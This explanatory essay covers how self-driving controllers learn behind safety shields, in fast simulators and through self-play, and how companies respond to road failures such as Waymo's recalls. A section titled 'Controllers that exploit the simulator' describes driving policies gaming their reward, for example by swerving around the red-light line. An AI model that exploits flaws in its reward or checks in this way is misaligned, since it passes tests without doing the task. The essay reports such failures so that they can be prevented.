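In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a real uncrewed ground vehicle learn behind a shield, which the 2019 studies had not done. In *From Learning to Mastery*, the same group had relied on a person's takeovers, and the vehicle needed about 80,000 steps before it could finish its route alone. *Beyond Safe Execution* instead used a filter to supervise the vehicle. The filter predicted the vehicle's path for each proposed target point, checked the clearance along that path and searched for a safe alternative if the check failed.

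A human driver first recorded 24 drives round obstacles, and the controller learned to imitate them. It then practised behind the filter on two new courses, one with a recorded route blocked and one shaped like a figure eight. For the final test the researchers switched the filter off, leaving only the low-level program that steers towards the target point. The controller completed all 20 runs on each course, while the version trained only by imitation completed 17 on the blocked course and 13 on the figure eight. With the filter on, 0.68% of the controller's actions on the blocked course needed correction, compared with 4.31% for the version trained only by imitation.

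On a corner that the controller had never practised, it succeeded 19 times out of 20. A fixed, hand-built controller, which used the same kind of safety check but did not learn, succeeded 17 times and touched the second obstacle in one recorded run, so safety checks of this kind can fail. The samples are small, and even 20 clean runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The courses also consisted of obstacles to drive round, so the filter did not have to predict the behaviour of other drivers, which is the hardest prediction.

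Xu and colleagues did include other vehicles, though only in simulation. They took controllers that collided often and retrained them on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction. Their filter allows an action only if every vehicle could then brake to a stop along its route without a collision. Retraining caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre without a filter and none with theirs.

All the filters that looked far enough ahead to check a braking manoeuvre prevented collisions entirely, while five that checked only the next step reduced them from 1.39 per kilometre to between 0.25 and 1.22. In the van example, a shield that checked only for contact in the next tenth of a second could let the car keep its speed until the van was 1.4 metres away, when no permitted action could help.

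### Dependence on the shield

A controller that never collides has no direct experience of the consequences of a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their controller never receives the collision penalty, that its value estimates are inaccurate in the states the shield avoids, and that it relies on the fallback policy if it ends up in one. In the van example, the controller could keep choosing to accelerate indefinitely, because the shield would always stop the car. Someone who later removed the shield, or installed the controller in a vehicle with a different one, would find out about this behavior only when the vehicle was on the road.

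An obvious reply is to keep the shield on permanently, as Waymo does with its onboard safety layer. Another is to charge the controller for each correction. Xu and colleagues subtract the following from the reward at every step:

ζ · Δt · ( |a − a′| / v_max + |ω − ω′| / δ_max )

a′ and ω′ are the acceleration and steering rate that the controller proposed, and a and ω are the ones the filter applied. Δt is the length of a step, v_max and δ_max are the speed and steering limits, and ζ scales the penalty. With the paper's settings (ζ = 3, Δt = 0.1 s, v_max = 50 km/h), turning a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² into braking at 6 m/s² gives a penalty of about 0.19. The controller is therefore penalized for a dangerous proposal without a crash.

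It seems to work. When Xu and colleagues tested the retrained controllers with the filter off, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. Retraining without a filter, on a reward that penalised short times to collision, reduced them only to 0.59. But they did not retrain with the filter but without the charge, so the charge may account for only part of the improvement.

Li and colleagues separated the effects more carefully. Their controller learns to imitate the filter's corrections, and a second network predicts how often the filter will have to step in later, which discourages choices of speed or position that would require a correction several seconds afterwards. In simulation with the filter off, the full method completed every test run safely, compared with 91.6% of runs without the prediction of later corrections and 86.4% without imitation of the corrections. The filter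 had supervised training in all three cases. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports a similar result for a much simpler machine, a physical cart that balances a pole, whose controller relied less on a built-in safe policy as it learned.

These methods teach the controller to stay within the shield's limits, so the controller also learns the shield's mistakes. If the shield wrongly approves an action, the method neither corrects nor penalises it. Training may even lead the controller towards such actions, because a controller that maximises speed will take any action the shield allows if it is faster.

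At the roundabout, for example, human drivers were as likely as not to enter ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.89 seconds away. The controllers trained by Xu and colleagues were as likely as not to enter when it was 1.39 seconds away. Their filter contains no rule about right of way, so the controllers entered whenever it certified that the other car could brake in time. This cut the median journey time by 14% without a collision, but every car in the simulation ran the same filter and broadcast its position and route. A human driver in the circulating car might be looking elsewhere and not brake in time. The test also excluded pedestrians and cyclists.

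Wrong assumptions about the vehicle itself can be just as serious. Suppose the shield in the van example is designed for braking at 6 m/s², but the car is on the slippery surface that Jiang and colleagues used, where tyres can manage only about 2.9 m/s². The shield would let the car hold 50 km/h until the van was 20.6 metres away. The car would then brake as hard as it could and still hit the van at about 35 km/h.

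Small prediction errors can also add up. Li and colleagues prove that if the real clearance is up to ε less than the filter predicts at each step, the total shortfall can approach ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the safety margin that the filter must preserve from one step to the next. With ρ = 0.9, an error of 5 centimetres per step can use up nearly half a metre of margin.

Some of this is fairly easy to fix. A developer can measure braking on a wet track and set the shield to assume the worst value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) goes further for a simulated car, using a shield that simulates the fallback manoeuvre ahead of time. The shield is provably valid because a stationary car is safe in that benchmark, but this assumption fails on a motorway, where stopping can cause a crash.

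The behaviour of other road users is harder to guard against. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* that fixed rules about gaps miss unexpected behaviour. They added a network that learned to predict the movements of surrounding cars, and penalised the controller when the network forecast a collision. Collisions in simulated traffic fell considerably but did not stop. Always assuming the worst is impractical, because a shield that allowed for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment would hardly let a car move through a town.

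Shields are therefore best suited to learning on a physical vehicle when the main uncertainty is how the vehicle itself will move and the developer can measure that uncertainty. A developer who trains this way should also test the controller with the shield off, somewhere a failure is harmless, and count the shield's corrections after release. To learn to avoid mistakes that involve other people, the controller still needs to experience collisions, and a simulator can supply many of them. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a racing controller that crashed 15,747 times in 48 hours of computing before it drove a small physical car.

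## Training on simulated crashes and mixed real and virtual tests

The value of simulated crashes depends on how the developer builds the simulator and chooses the scenes.

### The training loop

The program builds a scene with a road, a starting position and usually some traffic, and the controller drives one episode in it. The program then updates the controller using the record of that episode and repeats the process with a new scene.

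In 2020, MIT researchers used this loop to train a controller that later drove a full-size car. MIT News' *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road* describes their simulator, VISTA, which started from video of a person driving down a few roads. VISTA estimated the depth of each frame and turned its pixels into a 3D point cloud. When the controller steered away from the recorded path, VISTA moved the camera through the cloud and rendered the new view. The controller began by steering at random and received a signal only when it crashed. After each crash, the program moved it to another spot. Training took 10 to 15 hours.

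After 10,000 simulated kilometres, the researchers put the controller in a real car, where it drove on streets that were new to it. They also placed the car half off the road or in another lane, and it steered back within several seconds. Alexander Amini, the study's first author, said that other leading controllers failed this test because their training had not included such situations. The VISTA simulator simulated them without a real car leaving the road. The controller handled only steering, and the researchers left moving, reactive traffic for later work.

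### Speed and detail

The fastest simulators contain no images. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that Apple built. It represents a town as lanes, road edges and boxes, and gives the controller their positions and speeds. One machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) simulates 42 years of driving in an hour, for less than $5 per million kilometres.

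Other simulators produce what a camera would see. CARLA uses a game engine to draw a hand-modelled town, while reconstructions such as VISTA rework recorded images. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts the next camera frame from earlier frames and the car's latest action. The one behind *openpilot 0.11* generates 12.2 frames a second on one GPU. Since its video runs at five frames per second, that is about 2.4 times real time, compared with about 45,000 times per GPU for Gigaflow. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) takes a middle approach, drawing only boxes and lane lines, but from the driver's viewpoint and on the same processor that runs the controller.

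Reinforcement learning is practical only if the simulator runs fast enough. In *Learn 2 Rage*, Mares, Podgorski and Reid (2024) describe a 2022 racing contest that allowed one hour of practice on the final track, in a simulator that ran only in real time. Their first learned controllers never got round a track without a safety infraction. The team won by using hand-written rules to drive and a neural network to recognise the track surface.

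The fast simulators also simplify the crash itself, usually to an overlap between two boxes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained controllers this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use one on a real car. Their penalty for hitting another vehicle is

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second, so a collision at 50 km/h costs about 2.4C. Nothing bends, spins or stops working. Data from a wrecked car would have almost no use in such a simulator, except perhaps to set the penalty.

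### Which scenes teach the most

Ordinary traffic is poor training material because most of it is uneventful. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) at Waabi tested this on a simulated motorway in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*. One training set contained 834 scenes of free-flowing traffic with random densities and speeds. The other contained 783 scenes that each targeted a specific problem, such as merging between two cars or reacting when the car ahead brakes. The table shows how often their best controller collided after training on each set.

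| Training scenes | Collisions in free-flow tests | Collisions in targeted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| Targeted | 8.9% | 2.6% |

The controller given targeted training completed 90.3% of the tests in free-flowing traffic successfully, against 78.4% for the other controller, even though the other had practised in such traffic. Some of this advantage may come from slower driving, since the targeted controller covered less distance in those tests (172 metres against 229).

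Zhang and colleagues then varied road layouts and other drivers' behaviour separately. The controller collided in 7.0% of tests when only the layouts varied and in 2.2% when only the behaviour varied. This result partly reflects the controller's design: it picks from paths that already follow the lanes, so it needs less practice on new roads. The variety of roads may matter much more for a controller that isn't given such paths.

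Training can also save time by leaving easy driving out of the update. Gigaflow discards the steps whose estimated advantage is closest to zero, up to 80% of the total. A car driving straight along an empty road does about as well as the value network predicted, so the step would hardly change the controller.

### Restarting from a crash

A simulator can also save the state a few seconds before each crash and start new episodes from that state. If a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes contains about ten examples. If half of the episodes start from these saved states, the run contains about 5,000.

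The restart has to come early enough for the car to stop. The car from the previous section approaches a broken-down van at 50 km/h, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 0.3 seconds before the brakes take full effect. It needs 20.2 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 1.5 seconds at constant speed. From a restart one second before contact, the controller can learn to hit the van more slowly or to swerve, but not to stop in time. A restart three seconds before contact leaves 21 metres to spare.

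Restarts can also mislead the controller about how other drivers behave. Suppose one van driver in 1,000 cuts the corner without looking, and all the saved crashes involve such a driver. If half of the episodes replay those crashes exactly, about half of the van drivers in training are reckless. The controller cannot tell them from the others in advance, so it learns to treat every van as dangerous and may wait at the junction for far too long. A developer can avoid this by restoring the positions and speeds but letting the other drivers choose again. The varied reconstructions in *World Engine* do something similar, and its ordinary recorded driving also helps keep the proportions realistic.

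### Self-play

In Gigaflow, the controller being trained also controls the other road users, a method called self-play. Each simulated world contains up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all running the same neural network. Each has its own goal and reward weights, which the others cannot see. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

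The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days and cost less than $8,000 in computing, by Apple's figures. Some skills appeared only after more practice than real crashes could ever supply. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those in the right-hand lanes got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres of driving, all of them merged reliably.

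Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the controller in Waymax, a simulator that starts from traffic scenes Waymo recorded. The controller collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. They judged it at fault in only five of these, because in most of the others the vehicles overlapped from the start or a rule-based car swerved into it. In another test it drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. That comparison makes the controller look safer than it should, because every other road user in the test ran the same network with settings that favoured safety.

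The better Tartu controller collided in 2.20% of its Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's, though its network was only about a tenth of the size. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that even 100 billion training steps did not close the gap between controllers' performance with copies of themselves and with rule-based traffic. A controller trained only with copies of itself can come to rely on other cars' cooperation. The paper recommends Gigaflow's randomised rewards to address this.

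### Generated driving worlds

The newest simulators generate sensor data instead of drawing or rearranging it. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Because of that training, the World Model can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, move other road users, or replay a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The model generates both camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo uses these simulations to train its driving software on rare cases.

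Reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera filmed the scene from there. Generating the scene solves this problem. But Waymo's announcement offers only demonstrations, with no measurements of accuracy, and a convincing picture of snow on the Golden Gate Bridge does not guarantee that the simulated car slides the right distance.

A model that learns from recorded driving is particularly weak on crashes because it has seen very few of them. *ReSim* (2025) adds hazardous driving from a conventional simulator to the real recordings. This supplies the missing examples, but the model may also learn that simulator's errors.

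The best evidence that generated worlds help on real roads comes from comma.ai. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) showed that a controller could learn from either reprojected recordings or a learned simulator. The company's older simulator could reproduce only small changes of speed, so its controllers did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on motorways. After the company switched to a learned simulator for version 0.11, users of the test version chose network speed control more often than conventional cruise control, though this measures drivers' preferences rather than safety.

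### Three parts of the simulation gap

The simulated vehicle may move differently from the real one. In early training runs, Sisask and colleagues found that their cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. They added a friction limit and multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Controllers trained without these factors steered too much or too little in CARLA, another simulator, and made no meaningful progress there. A controller that fails when moved to another simulator is unlikely to work in a real car.

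This method is called domain randomisation. Instead of training for one set of vehicle properties φ, the program maximises the average over many:

E[ J(π, φ) ], with φ drawn at random in each episode

Here J(π, φ) is the expected reward of policy π in a simulator with properties φ, such as friction, steering response and brake delay. The *openpilot 0.11* simulator also varies the delay, road slope and response to the pedals. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) instead tested its controller with a delay, and reports that it recovered well in an NVIDIA simulator with an added lag of about 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres.

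Randomisation helps only if the range includes the real value. Sisask and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from a range of 0.7 to 1.3, but the slippery surface in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues allowed braking at only about 2.9 m/s², which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.3. On a bend with a 30-metre radius, the highest possible speed is about 52 km/h at 0.7 and 34 km/h at 0.3. If the range is very wide, a controller that cannot estimate the available grip must drive as if the road might be icy. A controller with memory can infer the grip from how the car responded to its last few actions, but the better Tartu controller had no memory.

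A developer can choose a sensible range by calibrating the simulator against track data. The developer drives a set of manoeuvres, repeats the same commands in the simulator and looks for the properties that minimise

Σ ( x_real(t) − x_sim(t, φ) )²

where x is the car's measured motion at time t. The manoeuvres need to be hard ones. In the tyre model that Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, use, friction has almost no effect on the forces in gentle driving. A day of careful laps could therefore reveal how stiff the tyres are but not when they will slide. To find that out, someone has to brake hard or skid on both dry and wet surfaces, with plenty of empty space around the car.

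Sensors are the second source of error. While working on its PilotNet steering network, NVIDIA found that glare, road texture and even slight colour fringes from the lens can affect driving on real roads. Gigaflow avoids the problem by leaving out perception, and its designers acknowledge that a working vehicle would need perception to be modelled much more closely. The Tartu controllers assume that every object is detected perfectly, even one behind a wall.

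Translating between simulated and real images can help a controller trained in simulation drive on real roads. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a controller that learned to steer in simulation while another part of the network learned this translation. On a real road, it followed its lane for 3 kilometres between interventions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a camera-based controller through self-play and then adapts only its perception to real images, with good results on benchmarks of real-world data. These methods can make simulated and real images look alike to the controller, but they can't add an effect that is missing from both sets of images, such as dried mud on the lens.

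Other road users are the hardest part of a simulation to get right, because no track test can calibrate their behaviour. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed behaviour in only one case. The controllers had found a way of sharing the road that worked between themselves but differed from the one people use in Tartu. When a pedestrian was already on a crossing, the car drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

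*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this drift away from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and counters it by rewarding actions that a model of human driving rates as likely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), controllers trained on 100 maps had at-fault collisions in 28.9% of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut this to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on a wider variety of scenes helped more. Controllers trained on 10,000 maps without human data had at-fault collisions in 3.2% of tests.

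Pedestrians also move differently from cars. Gigaflow uses the same bicycle-like equations for all its road users, so a pedestrian cannot step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separate equations of motion and rewards, but these still come from a designer's idea of how people behave.

### Controllers that exploit the simulator

In reinforcement learning, exploiting an error in the simulator can be the easiest way to raise the reward. The Tartu simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. The researchers discovered this in CARLA, which detects red-light violations differently. About 16% of the 110 violations they inspected were of this kind. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction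 itself on red.

Networks trained by imitation can also learn shortcuts. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes how NVIDIA shifted and rotated recorded images to make the car seem off-centre, then trained the network to steer back. The software assumed a flat world, so the shift distorted upright objects such as utility poles. A network could use this distortion to work out how far the image had been moved, and so how much to correct, without using the road in the image. Networks that NVIDIA trained on these images, with the human driver's path as the target, drove poorly on real roads. NVIDIA switched the target to the centre of the lane and began mixing images from several cameras, which makes the distortion a less reliable clue.

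Comma.ai had the same trouble with its older, hand-coded simulator, and the risk of controllers exploiting the simulator's flaws limited how far the company could improve them. It expects this not to happen with its learned simulator, which has two billion parameters, as long as the controller is much smaller. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since even a small network can exploit one consistent flaw. A sensible check is to run the controller in a second simulator with different flaws, as happened by luck with the red lights, and then in a real car.

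### A real car among virtual road users

A developer can replace part of the simulator with a real vehicle. Chen, Cao and colleagues at Ohio State University drive a car on an open site with nothing to hit. Satellite positioning measures the car's position and heading, and a computer moves a virtual car in the same way through a virtual town. Virtual sensors detect the traffic there and send their data to the real car's control unit. If a virtual pedestrian steps out, the real car brakes, and if it brakes too late, the collision happens only in the simulation.

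A real pedestrian can take part in the test from a separate field. A phone tracks and broadcasts their movements, and the computer places the pedestrian and the car in the same virtual street. The test therefore uses a person's movements rather than those of a dummy on a rail. But a pedestrian who carries only a phone cannot see the virtual car approaching, so they will not hesitate or jump back as they might in a real street.

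The Ohio State team proposes mixed real and virtual tests as the third stage of development. The first stage uses a mathematical model of the car. The second connects the real control computer to that model, which exposes signal delays and steering commands that no real car could follow. The third adds the real car, and tests on public roads come last.

Mixed tests remove most of the difference between simulated and real vehicle dynamics, because the tyres, brakes, suspension and delays are all real. In this form, they do little to make the sensor data more realistic, since the control unit receives virtual data. Waabi keeps more of the real surroundings by adding synthetic traffic around a truck on a real road. Neither approach makes the virtual drivers behave more like people.

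These tests also run in real time. At one attempt a minute, an eight-hour day provides 480 attempts, far too few to train a controller from scratch. The tests are better for correcting a controller already trained in simulation and for finding where the simulator is wrong.

### Lessons that need a physical vehicle

Developers need a physical car when they do not yet know the physics well enough to simulate it, but very few of those cases require a collision.

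| What the controller has to learn | Cheapest adequate source | Impact needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a drift out of lane | Simulator | No |
| Merging and judging gaps | Simulator with varied drivers, checked against real traffic | No |
| Braking and steering at the limit of grip | Real car on an empty track, then a calibrated simulator | No |
| Coping with glare, spray and dirt on the sensors | Real sensors on a real vehicle | No |
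| Noticing that the car has touched something | Real car and a soft target | Light contact |
| Controlling the car after a hard impact | A few instrumented crashes, then a simulator | Yes |

Real crash data can help with the last of these only if the simulator keeps running after contact and models a damaged car.

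## Learning from failures on public roads

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. It hit nobody and received no ticket. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it was the first known case of a fault that led to the recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's own tests had not caught the fault before it reached public roads.

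### From an incident to training data

A developer who wants to train on such an event first needs a record of it. One two-megapixel camera that takes ten uncompressed colour pictures a second produces 216 gigabytes an hour, and a robotaxi has many cameras as well as lidar and radar. Even with compression, a fleet cannot send everything over a mobile network. Software on the car therefore detects triggers, such as contact, hard braking or a short time to collision, and marks the surrounding seconds for upload.

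Those triggers would probably have missed the school bus incident. The car did not brake hard or come close to hitting anything, and it was doing what its software had calculated to be right. A program has to search for cars that move past an extended stop arm to find the event, and somebody has to think of writing that search.

Software then reconstructs the clip as a scene with the road layout, the position and speed of every road user, and the state of the bus's lights and stop arm. Anything the sensors could not detect remains unknown, so if the bus hid part of the pavement, the developer has to decide whether to put a child there.

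The developer then varies the scene so that the stop arm comes out late, other cars pass the bus, or a child crosses. The set also needs parked buses with their lights off, or the controller may learn to stop for every bus.

Finally, each scene needs a label or a reward. For imitation learning, the label could be a corrected action: stay still until the arm folds in. Reinforcement learning needs more care, because the simple junction reward, which counts only progress, time and collisions, would favour the mistake. The car made progress and hit nothing. The developer has to add a penalty B for passing the arm:

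r = p − k − C·c − B·b

where b is 1 in the step where the car passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bus stands for 30 seconds, with ten steps a second, k = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The charge for waiting comes to about 9.5. The rest of the trip, worth V if the car sets off at once, loses 95% of its value because it starts 300 steps later. Waiting therefore scores higher only if

B > 9.5 + 0.95V

If the penalty were smaller, the controller could practise on thousands of reconstructed buses and still learn to drive past them. Retraining then proceeds as it does for any simulated failure, with ordinary driving mixed in so that the controller keeps its existing skills.

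### Near misses and calls for help

Near misses are far more common than crashes, but their outcome often depends on what another road user does. Suppose a robotaxi turns across the path of a van travelling at 50 km/h, and the van driver brakes at 6 m/s² and stops four metres short. A driver who reacted half a second later would have started braking about seven metres further on and hit the robotaxi at roughly 21 km/h. A developer can rerun the scene with a range of reaction times and score the robotaxi's decision by the average result. This score is a fairer label than "no collision", which mostly reflects the van driver's alertness.

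Requests for remote assistance are another source. A driverless car can send a remote operator a question about a scene its software cannot interpret confidently. Using the answers as training labels is risky because they can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding.

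If the developer trained on that answer, the controller would learn to distrust a correct perception. Training it to copy the surrounding traffic would be no better, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. Someone had to go back and check the video to get a reliable label. The event is still valuable because it shows that waiting was a reasonable way to resolve the car's doubt and that the assistance procedure needed testing.

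### Failures that nobody records

Learning from road incidents favours the kinds of failure that people notice. If failures of type i happen nᵢ times a month and each has a probability qᵢ of being found, the training set receives about nᵢqᵢ of them a month. A type that happens 100 times with a 5% chance of discovery supplies about five examples, while one that happens ten times with a 90% chance supplies about nine, so training would put more weight on the rarer problem. The developer could correct for this by weighting each example by 1/qᵢ, but seldom knows qᵢ, and when qᵢ is zero there are no examples to weight.

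School buses are monitored unusually closely. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. By 5 December 2025, the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars and Atlanta's public schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Differences in cameras, traffic or the number of robotaxis could each explain why Austin's count was higher. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident. Robotaxis that pass cyclists too closely are probably reported less often, because a cyclist usually has no camera and no school district to write a letter.

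Comparing two separate sources can show roughly how many events both missed. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 30 illegal passes, bus cameras find 20, and 12 appear in both sets. The monitoring found 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%, so the true total is about 30/0.6 = 50. Together the sources found 38 different events, which leaves about 12 that neither found. This estimate assumes that the sources are independent. If both tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, the real number of missed events is higher.

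### The school-bus fault and its return

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. This regression required both the old feature and the new prediction method.

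Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo formally decided to issue a recall. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The violations continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo said an update would solve the problem. NHTSA knew of the letter by 24 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. A delayed update cannot explain the January incident, but that incident's immediate cause was the agent's wrong answer, not the fault described in the recall.

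In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported school bus violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence and pursue it.

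### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The car's perception had worked, at least in part, but its decision to keep going was wrong. Waymo has not explained in its filing why the software slowed the car but did not stop it. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also risky.

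The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

The restrictions depended on knowing that a flood was likely. On 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (Quartz, 2026). A passenger told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main. It halted service in Atlanta, Austin,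 Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since April.

Waymo reopened its San Antonio service to customers in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that Waymo had improved how the software detects floodwater and adjusts the route, and had made its weather alerts react faster. It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy that the recall promised. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that several cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco in November, and that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms. The company still relies partly on keeping its cars off the road in severe weather.

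### Freeway construction zones

The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and at least 13 incidents. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

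In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides began returning in late July, first in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

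So the remedy was formally complete. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more closed-lane incidents then happened between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo withdrew from freeways everywhere else. Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on that recall's remedy in late November.

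There were 13 incidents before the first remedy and 11 after it, so the remedy was insufficient. We can't tell whether the incident rate fell without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This protects road workers, but when a specialist takes over before the cones, the team can't see what the car would have done. The team can recover some of that information by continuing the scene in a simulator from the moment of takeover.

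The school-bus and construction-zone faults both involved a conflict between two sensible aims. A car should avoid blocking a school bus but also stay behind its stop arm, and it should avoid hazards in a construction zone but also respect the cones. Adding examples of buses or cones helps only if training also teaches the car the right priority between these aims. In the filings for the 2025 recall and the two from spring 2026, Waymo does not specify whether it made any of its fixes by retraining a network, changing conventional code or both.

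### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall also covered 4,488 vehicles. It followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand account of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, which was 182 days after the crash.

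This case shows why the start of a training clip matters. If the developer saves only the last three seconds, the clip may not show the officer. The junction will then seem clear, with no visible reason for the car to wait, and the controller could learn to hesitate at every junction. A longer clip includes the signal, but that helps only if the controller retains the signal until the officer reappears.

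### What the crash rates show

These incidents are weak evidence of how often robotaxis crash. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it produces these figures itself and benefits from them. Potter repeats them in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* without giving a method. Waymo's statement on the November recalls describes the comparison group only as statistically comparable human benchmarks.

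The calculation behind such a percentage is simple:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

Suppose robotaxis had five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. Allowing for chance, the robotaxis' true average over that distance could be anywhere from about two to 12, so the reduction would still be at least 88%. Choosing the human benchmark is harder. It should match the robotaxis' cities, types of road and times of day. It also has to allow for minor human crashes that nobody reports, because robotaxis record theirs.

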